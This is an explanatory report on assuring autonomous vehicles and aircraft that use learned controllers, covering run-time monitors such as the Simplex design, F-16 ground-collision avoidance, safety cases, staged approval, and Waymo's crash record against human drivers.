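The freight aircraft's complex controller might choose routes, save fuel and steer through traffic, while the backup only turns away from the nearest aircraft, levels off and circles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex controller proposes commands, but they take effect only while the monitor allows it.

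The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres a second has not hit anything, but its brakes could not stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

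### A switching rule for a car

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop.

The monitor must act before the gap falls to 50 metres, so its threshold needs a margin for error. If the distance sensor can overstate the gap by 3 metres, a true gap of 50 metres may appear as 53. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car also travels 2 metres between checks. The threshold should therefore be 55 metres.

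If the sensor reads more than 55 metres, the true gap is more than 52, so at the next check it is still more than 50. If the reading has then fallen to 55 or less, the backup takes over and has room to stop. This proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so the controller could be a neural network or a random number generator.

It does depend on what those commands can do before the brakes take effect. If the complex controller accelerated at 2 m/s² throughout the delay, the car would reach 21 m/s and need more than 54 metres to stop. The monitor has to allow for the worst command available. It also has to allow for the road surface, because halving the braking to 2.5 m/s² in the wet raises the stopping distance from 50 metres to 90.

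### What the developer still has to prove

The developer has to prove five things:

- The monitor detects every approach to the boundary in time, given the stated sensor errors.
- The switch always passes on the selected controller's commands, and only those, within the permitted delay.
- The backup keeps the vehicle safe from every state in which the monitor might call on it.
- Nothing the complex controller does can stop, delay or corrupt the other three parts.
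- The assumptions about braking, sensors and surroundings hold wherever the vehicle operates.

Two programs that have no code in common may still share a processor, a power supply or an operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system fault crashes the backup or the monitor, the guarantee no longer holds, even if both are correct.

The developer does not have to prove that the complex controller is correct, trace its behaviour to requirements or show that its training data were complete. But the parts that restrain the controller must meet the assurance level it would otherwise have needed. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a function would have needed Level A, its monitor, switch and backup need Level A. For the freight aircraft's avoidance function, the developer must therefore meet all 71 objectives of DO-178C, but for a program much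 smaller than the complex controller.

Some designs relax the requirement on the backup as well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks while the system runs. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the system keeps the latest sequence that passed the check in case the next one fails. In a simulated case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. With this design, the developer has to verify the checker and its model of how the aircraft moves.

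The quality of the complex controller still matters, because monitors and backups can fail too. As with the glider encounters, the developer can separately test how often the complex controller does something dangerous and how often the protection then fails, and multiply the two rates. If the controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the protection fails one time in a million, the system meets the one-in-a-billion limit. But if an update made the complex controller do something dangerous once an hour, the system would exceed the limit by a factor of 1,000 with the same protection.

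### The ASTM standard

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns the Simplex idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that its maker did not develop to accepted aviation standards. This includes neural networks, car parts with a long service record, and products whose source code is unavailable.

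The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the backup uses them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements that should agree. The designer sets outer bounds that the protection must keep the aircraft from crossing, and a trigger threshold inside them. The backup controls the aircraft in the recovery region between the threshold and the outer bounds.

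Designers must also calculate coverage, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one backup can deal with it. If the freight aircraft's monitor works only in clear air and its backup turn is safe only above 300 metres, the coverage is clear air above 300 metres. The designer must either keep the aircraft within those conditions or add a monitor that works in cloud and a backup that is safe at lower altitudes.

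One of the standard's worked examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, which EASA's draft rules would forbid. The monitor keeps the autopilot within limits, and a pilot can take over if the backup also fails. The example is not an approved design, and the standard noted that no accepted guidance yet existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions. The standard sets no failure rates, leaving the assurance level to the aircraft's safety assessment.

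### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The system with the strongest service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter, supervises human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it, but a disoriented or unconscious pilot doesn't need to do anything. In ASTM's terms, the pilot is the complex function that the system monitors.

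Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, as did AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, which had earlier published a similar count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. These counts don't show how often the system failed to act when it should have. Even so, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and in several of the rescues the pilot could not have recovered alone. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported that work to expand and upgrade the system was continuing.

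Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 550 recoveries. That rate is very good for a system that acts only when a trained pilot is about to hit the ground, though it would be very poor for a flight-control program in constant use.

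Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its success with human pilots does not show that a monitor could restrain a learned controller equally well. A fighter pilot seldom flies at the ground by mistake, but a poorly trained network might do so every few minutes.

### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Its "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test school, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve.

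The air force installed machine-learning agents in the aircraft in late 2022 and left the trips unchanged. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles an hour, a distance an aircraft covers in just over a second at that speed.

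The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agents during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips did so, so the agents may have flown well or the trips may have acted before the pilots needed to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the agents first trained in simulations with no rule against overstressing the airframe, and engineers added such limits before the live flights.

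In 2026 the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes agents that used live infrared data to steer towards a target in April, and a separate test of stronger rules to keep agents within limits set by their users.

The X-62A is good evidence that a fixed set of limits can let engineers fly and change immature software quickly without losing the aircraft. It is weaker evidence for an aircraft with nobody on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The network's own run-time protection is the first layer, the safety trips are the second, and a human safety pilot is the last. On the freight aircraft,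 a machine would have to replace the safety pilot as the last layer.

### Delegated oversight

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 addresses that case through delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" would replace the person watching a Level 3 aircraft. On the freight aircraft, such a system might monitor the fuel, the radio link and the distance to other traffic, and command the backup to circle or return.

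*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA wants the oversight system to emulate a watchful human, in order to satisfy the requirement for effective human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. This is doubtful, because the article refers to oversight by natural persons. People would still choose the oversight system's limits, but months before the flight, without knowing what the aircraft would encounter.

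Emulating a human also conflicts with the Simplex principle. A monitor deserves more trust than the controller it supervises because it is simple, but a human supervisor is useful partly for noticing things that nobody listed, such as smoke from an airfield. An oversight system that checks 200 limits can be verified but would not detect the smoke. One that recognises anything a person would find odd probably needs its own neural network, which would also have to be verified. EASA would do better to define the oversight system by the hazards it must detect than by its resemblance to a person.

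### Monitors that share a sensor

A monitor and a complex controller can fail together, just as separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs. If both use the same camera and the sun blinds it, neither detects a glider.

ASTM's input manager might not help, because a dazzled camera can still send images in the correct format at the correct rate. A different kind of sensor would help more. Auto GCAS works well partly because it relies on satellite positioning and a terrain map, which still work when the pilot faints. In the Cruise collision, by contrast, the pull-over manoeuvre relied on the same wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position as the rest of the software.

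### Needless interventions

The car's 55-metre threshold would be unusable in ordinary traffic. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the car ahead at 20 metres a second leaves 40 metres, so the monitor would brake constantly. The developer can reduce the threshold by taking into account that the car ahead also needs room to stop. If that car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels another 25 metres, and the required gap falls from 50 to 25 metres before margins. But if it hits a parked lorry, it stops almost at once and 25 metres is too little. The developer has to choose between a monitor that interferes with normal driving and one that depends on an assumption about how quickly the car ahead can stop.

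Sensor errors cause false alarms too. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars has 36 such events an hour. In some of them, another car would hit the braking car from behind. ASTM therefore tells designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between controllers. Auto GCAS limits false alarms by waiting until after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

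Another approach is to replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that repeatedly predicts where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft and how close it would come to a limit. It then mixes the two sets of commands using a number λ between 0 and 1:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

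Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. If the pilot orders a descent of 10 metres a second towards a minimum height and the backup would fly level, the aircraft descends at 7 metres a second when λ = 0.3 and flies level when λ = 1.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A 14 times over five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break limits on height, acceleration and position. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics, which depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

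### Hazards without a rule

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers gave it, so it cannot protect against hazards they did not foresee or knew about but could not cover. Auto GCAS protects an F-16 from collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, and AFRL attributes about 24 per cent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. The laboratory has flight-tested a combined system for both, but said that it lacked a suitable data link for operational use.

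Writing limits is still easier than specifying everything an autonomous system should do. The monitor needs only a list of forbidden courses, not the best route round a storm. Some general limits also protect against problems with unforeseen causes. A minimum height protects the freight aircraft whether it is sinking because of a software error, a laser shone into its camera or something new.

### Machines with no safe place to stop

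The car's backup has to work only for the few seconds it takes to stop the car. Auto GCAS also works for seconds and then returns control to the pilot, who may have regained consciousness. If the freight aircraft's backup makes it circle, the aircraft is safe only until the fuel runs low or more traffic arrives. Eventually the backup has to land the aircraft, which means finding a runway and avoiding other aircraft. The backup was supposed to be simpler than the complex controller, but each of these abilities makes the two more alike.

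Nagarajan and colleagues describe another approach, from a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo aircraft. The aircraft flies over unpopulated land, and if it crosses its geofence, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach people, so the backup controller can be very simple. This plan is reasonable over empty country, but not for an aircraft that flies over towns and shares airspace with airliners.

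### Whether the burden shrinks or moves

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One requires extensive verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. The other calculates safe escape paths during operation and assumes nothing in advance about the backup. Both shift the burden of verification from the complex controller to elsewhere in the system, so their value depends on whether the burden is smaller there.

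The verification task gets much smaller when conventional instruments can measure the danger and a simple manoeuvre can escape it. Terrain, geofences, speed and structural loads all meet both conditions. The developer has to verify a short program instead of a million weights, and can retrain the complex controller without repeating the whole approval. ASTM lists easier upgrades among the main benefits of the design, though the developer should still check how often each new version triggers the backup.

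A run-time monitor helps little when it needs information that only the learned component can supply. To keep the freight aircraft away from a glider that broadcasts nothing, a monitor must first detect the glider. If a conventional radar could do that at Level A, the aircraft would not need to depend on the camera network for safety. If no conventional sensor can, the monitor will miss the same gliders that the network misses. With run-time assurance, a network that decides how to fly is therefore much easier to justify than one that is the only means of detecting traffic. In airspace where every aircraft must broadcast its position, a simple receiver could give the monitor the information it needs, and an agency could accept a learned flight planner there long before it accepted a learned traffic detector.

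## Safety cases and approval in stages

An agency may receive test results, simulations, proofs, training records and a description of the run-time monitor, each covering a different part of the machine under its own assumptions. It must then decide whether this evidence, taken together, shows that the machine is safe. A safety case connects the evidence in one argument. It also states the argument's assumptions so that an auditor can check them, as Adler and Klaes explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

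Most machinery standards assign a safety function an integrity level and list the measures that each level requires. Adler and Klaes think this works poorly for learned components, because the standards don't state how much any measure reduces software faults, so nobody can work out which measures would be equally effective for a neural network. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, while learned classifiers commonly get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs wrong. A safety case lets the developer explain why its own combination of measures is enough.

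### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers along 3 kilometres of public road between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 25 km/h. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in daylight when the road is free of ice. The developer divides this claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found every serious hazard on the route | Hazard analysis, six months of recordings, review by local bus drivers | Traffic stays much as recorded |
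| The shuttle detects anyone in its path at 20 metres | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss | Staged crossings resemble real ones |
| The shuttle can stop within 20 metres | Calculation and brake tests | The brakes slow it by at least 4 m/s² |
| After hitting anything, it stays still until a person has looked around and under it | Proof about the program, drills with staff | The contact sensors work |
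| The shuttle runs the version that produced this evidence | Software and hardware records | The records are accurate |

At 25 km/h the shuttle needs about 9.5 metres to stop, 3.5 metres during a half-second delay and 6 metres while braking. By the zero-failure rule, the staged crossings support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000.

Some assumptions come from suppliers. In the modular approach that Adler and Klaes describe, a component's supplier writes a case that holds only under stated conditions, and the vehicle's developer must show that those conditions are met. Their example is an infrared camera, which can detect a worker only if enough heat gets through the worker's clothing. If the shuttle used such a camera, its developer would have to consider people in thick winter coats.

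Suppose a reviewer notices that every staged crossing used a dummy of a walking adult. Many people near a hospital use wheelchairs, and the detector's training data may have included few of them. Philosophers call this doubt an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for believing that the shuttle won't hit anyone without showing that it will. A video of the shuttle failing to react to a wheelchair user would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If the developer leaves the doubt unanswered, the second sub-claim fails, and the top claim fails with it even if the brakes are good. The developer could stage more crossings, but 300 wheelchair crossings without a miss would only support the claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 100.

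### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft type had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, meaning it might happen to one aircraft in the life of the fleet. The board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. Anyone trying to disprove the rating could have done so from the maintenance records.

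Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the loss, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not made this clear to the ministry. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

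Critics of safety cases argue that an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. In 2011 Nancy Leveson argued that safety analysis should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod is stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against the method, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe could have filled in a checklist just as badly. But a bad case can look much like a good one, since both are long documents that reach the same conclusion. An agency needs some way to tell them apart. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and involve the people who operate and maintain the system.

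### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for the argument itself. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose the developer shows that the shuttle detects pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, and concludes that it detects everyone. The conclusion follows only with a "side claim" that nobody else uses the road. Writing the side claim down makes it easier for someone to notice that it overlooks, for example, children on scooters. If the developer can't make a step deductive, they must mark the gap in the case.

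The evidence must also distinguish between the claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of this, in which e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c is its negation:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Suppose the shuttle has a 98 per cent chance of going a week without complaints if its detector is good enough and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. The measure is 0.03/1.93, or about 0.02, so the quiet week is almost no evidence that the detector is good enough. If 3,000 crossings without a miss have a 90 per cent chance with a good detector and a 5 per cent chance with a poor one, the measure is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise engineers to make such comparisons informally, because engineers rarely have good figures for the probabilities.

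The people who write a safety case also have to search for defeaters and record each one with their answer to it. A separate team may write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The case is ready when its writers have dealt with every doubt they have found and see no remaining credible doubt that would change the conclusion. They may deliberately accept a minor doubt after examining it. In practice, the search ends when people run out of ideas or time, so the standard depends on who is searching.

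The more sub-claims an argument depends on, the more confident the developer must be in each. If the shuttle's five sub-claims are independent and the developer is 95 per cent confident of each, its confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. With twenty such sub-claims, it would be 36 per cent. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods that use more elaborate calculations of confidence, and got implausible results from all of them after slightly altering the examples.

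There is little evidence that these remedies work. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers, and leave the usefulness of countercases for later evaluation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote model arguments for autonomous vehicles for the British defence laboratory Dstl, and held two workshops at which outside specialists looked for defeaters. The workshops show that specialists can use the method, but not that it helps them find more of the real faults. Researchers could test that by planting faults in several safety cases and comparing how many reviewers find with each method.

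A search for defeaters might well have exposed the Nimrod's leak rate, because somebody would have had to ask what evidence could contradict the safety case. It would have helped less with a contractor that kept quiet about unfinished work. To catch that, the agency needs reviewers who can see the whole hazard record and do not depend on the contractor's approval.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies the safety case to vehicles without a human driver. Koopman was its main author. The developer has to write a safety case, justify the level of risk it treats as acceptable, and submit the case to an independent assessor. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum accident rate.

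Much of the standard lists topics that the case must cover, with examples of hazards and of arguments that tend to go wrong. The topics include sensors, training data, maintenance, and interactions with passengers and other road users. A developer may argue that some items do not apply. The lists can remind an engineer of something forgotten, such as wheelchair users. But developers may work through them as the Nimrod's engineers worked through their paperwork.

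UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking the case after release, using safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold that tests a particular claim. For the shuttle, an attendant could count how often a person enters its path without the shuttle detecting them in time. Five such events in the first 1,000 crossings would be strong evidence against the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, even if the attendant braked each time and nobody was hurt. The developer could then find the error in its argument before an accident happened.

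### Widening authority step by step

An agency can allow limited use of the shuttle under supervision, examine the results, and then permit wider use, rather than banning it or approving it everywhere.

| Stage | What the shuttle may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run empty on a closed road | Staged crossings, brake tests, deliberate faults |
| 2 | Carry passengers with an attendant who can brake | Record of every intervention and missed detection |
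| 3 | Run without an attendant in daylight, with remote staff | Accidents, near misses, and how quickly staff respond |
| 4 | Run after dark, or on a second route | New tests for darkness or for that route |

Dynamic certification is a proposal for approving autonomous systems in stages. An approval would consist of permitted uses, each paired with a context, such as "carry passengers" with "hospital route, daylight". The developer begins by describing the system's parts, the contexts it should handle, the correct behaviour in each, and the variations it should tolerate, then revises this description as evidence arrives. Early-phase testing happens in the laboratory or in models, often before the developer has built anything. Transitional testing puts the system into difficult real conditions under close control to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing monitors ordinary use and checks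 whether users want the behaviour the developer specified. A system can also move back a stage.

The proposal's supporters compare it to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A new drug goes first to a few people under close observation, then to larger groups, and doctors continue to report side effects after approval. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that occurs in 1 in 10,000, so drug regulators also approve products before they can detect the rarest harms.

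Supporters of the comparison acknowledge that the drug procedures can't simply be copied. A drug's formula stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, but a company may change a vehicle's software every few weeks. Pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, haven't consented to the risk. Drug trials also usually assign patients to treatment or control groups at random, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers. The proposal's worked example is a simplified model of a drone and a delivery robot on a grid of streets, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that an agency could run it.

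### How a safe record supports a longer one

Staged approval assumes that safe operation so far justifies a little more. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the shuttle will never cause a serious accident on its route, but has no idea how dangerous it is if that belief is wrong. Before the first trip, the risk of a serious accident could be as high as 10 per cent, because a very dangerous shuttle might crash almost at once. Once the shuttle has travelled some distance without an accident, it is unlikely to be that dangerous. The table gives the highest possible risk in the next stage, across all the accident rates a dangerous shuttle might have.

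| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a serious accident in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance already covered | 0.4% |
| The same distance again | 2.6% |
| Ten times the distance already covered | 7.3% |

After 10,000 kilometres without an accident, the agency could allow another 1,000 at a risk of no more than 0.4 per cent. After 100,000 kilometres, it could allow another 10,000 at the same risk. The permitted distance can therefore grow with the accident-free record. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of cautious reasoning for road miles, but they apply it to a claim about the accident rate instead of to the next period.

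The result depends on the initial 90 per cent confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of a failure at 50 per cent if the next stage were as long as the record so far. The initial confidence has to come from the safety case, so staged approval can't replace it. The first stage also has the weakest support, so the shuttle should begin on a closed road or with an attendant.

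A record from one stage may not apply to the next. Trips on which the attendant braked don't show that the shuttle would have stopped by itself, and daylight trips provide little evidence about whether it can see people after dark.

### After an update or an incident

Suppose the developer installs a new detector that works better in rain. The 3,000 staged crossings tested the old detector, so the developer has to repeat them. The brake tests still apply, but if the new detector takes a second longer to respond, the shuttle travels another 7 metres before braking and the developer has to recalculate the stopping distance. The links in a safety case help engineers find the evidence that an update affects, though an effect that nobody anticipated will have no link. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues' model argument for changes includes separate claims that the agreed change is adequate, that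 the developer has implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the equipment for delivering updates is adequate.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for the US Defense Department. Approval would remain valid only while the developer follows a plan for maintaining it, with new checks periodically and after significant events. The rule accounts for changes in the system's surroundings as well as its software, but the framework leaves most of the methods to the developer.

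After an accident, the agency can withdraw permission or reduce it while investigators find out which claim was false. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did both to Cruise in 2023. In August, after a collision with a fire engine, it had the company halve its active fleet. In October, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, it suspended the company's driverless permits. Staged approval works only if the agency receives accurate reports, and the department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about the safety of its cars.

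A repair also needs evidence that it works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said the violations had continued after an earlier update meant to prevent them. None of the reported violations in Austin had injured a child, so injury records alone would not have revealed the fault.

### Waymo's safety record

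Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own researchers compare the cars' crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

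| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

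Waymo shows its confidence intervals in charts. The intervals above are calculated from its rounded figures and treat the human crash rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for error in the comparison with human drivers. The first three rows of counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

The comparison depends on several adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human rate because it assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all five places, at 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reduction is greatest in San Francisco mainly because the human rate is highest there.

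Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones by counting crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, per mile driven. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has also crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing that with the one crash in 200 miles would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human-driven cars.

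*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the reports that companies must send to the federal government, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

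The two analyses give different results for individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, while Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 71 per cent in Phoenix and 90 per cent in San Francisco. The analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash and use different human benchmarks, so both could be right. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to trust the overall finding of a reduction more than the figure for any one city. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

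Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the further criticism that average human drivers include people who are distracted or driving old cars, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic braking and good sensors. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared it with human drivers of recent cars over 25 million miles and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims. This comparison accounts for old cars but not for distracted drivers. Koopman also argues that overall figures can work as publicity and hide unusual failures and traffic jams. The school buses support his point about unusual failures.

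Waymo's results also combine all its software versions and come from cities without significant snow. The record is good evidence that the service as a whole has injured far fewer people than average human drivers would have over the same distance. It is weaker evidence about the latest version, and it can't establish the injury rate on freeways or in a snowy city.

### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

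Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if no one died. But people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him.

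Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count both deaths. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles at the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. This figure is rough because death rates on city streets differ from the national average.

The low number of serious injuries suggests that deaths are probably less frequent too, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a rare software fault could cause a few very severe crashes without much affecting total injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator and cover only crashes that human drivers had, not new kinds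 that software might cause.

### Britain, California and the United Nations

Governments are using these forms of evidence in different combinations.

| | Great Britain | California | UN draft regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Developer certifies that the vehicle is safe to deploy | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
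| Main decision | Government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | State grants separate permits for testing, deployment and paid rides | National authority approves the driving system |
| Stages | Pilot permits before the full scheme | With a safety driver, then without, then public use | Left mostly to national rules |
| After approval | Monitoring, independent investigation, suspension | Crash reports, restrictions, suspension | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |

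Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, under permits that last up to five years. A taxi pilot also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so London's transport authority could refuse a service that the national government would permit.

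California has the clearest stages. A company needs DMV permits first to test with a driver, then to test without one, and then to deploy. To charge passengers, it also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than three months later Cruise had lost its permits, while Waymo later expanded. The stages had not shown a difference between the two companies beforehand, but they let the state stop Cruise without stopping Waymo.

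Rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 would require a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. That distance can expose a very poor system. But at the human rate in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so a system several times worse than a human could easily finish the test without injuring anyone. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV evidence about violations that hurt nobody.

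The UN's forum on vehicle regulations writes technical rules that many countries adopt. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, the manufacturer supplies a safety case, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer reports how the vehicle performs in service. The forum prepared two versions because European countries and Japan approve vehicles before sale, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own. National traffic law would still determine where a driverless vehicle may operate.

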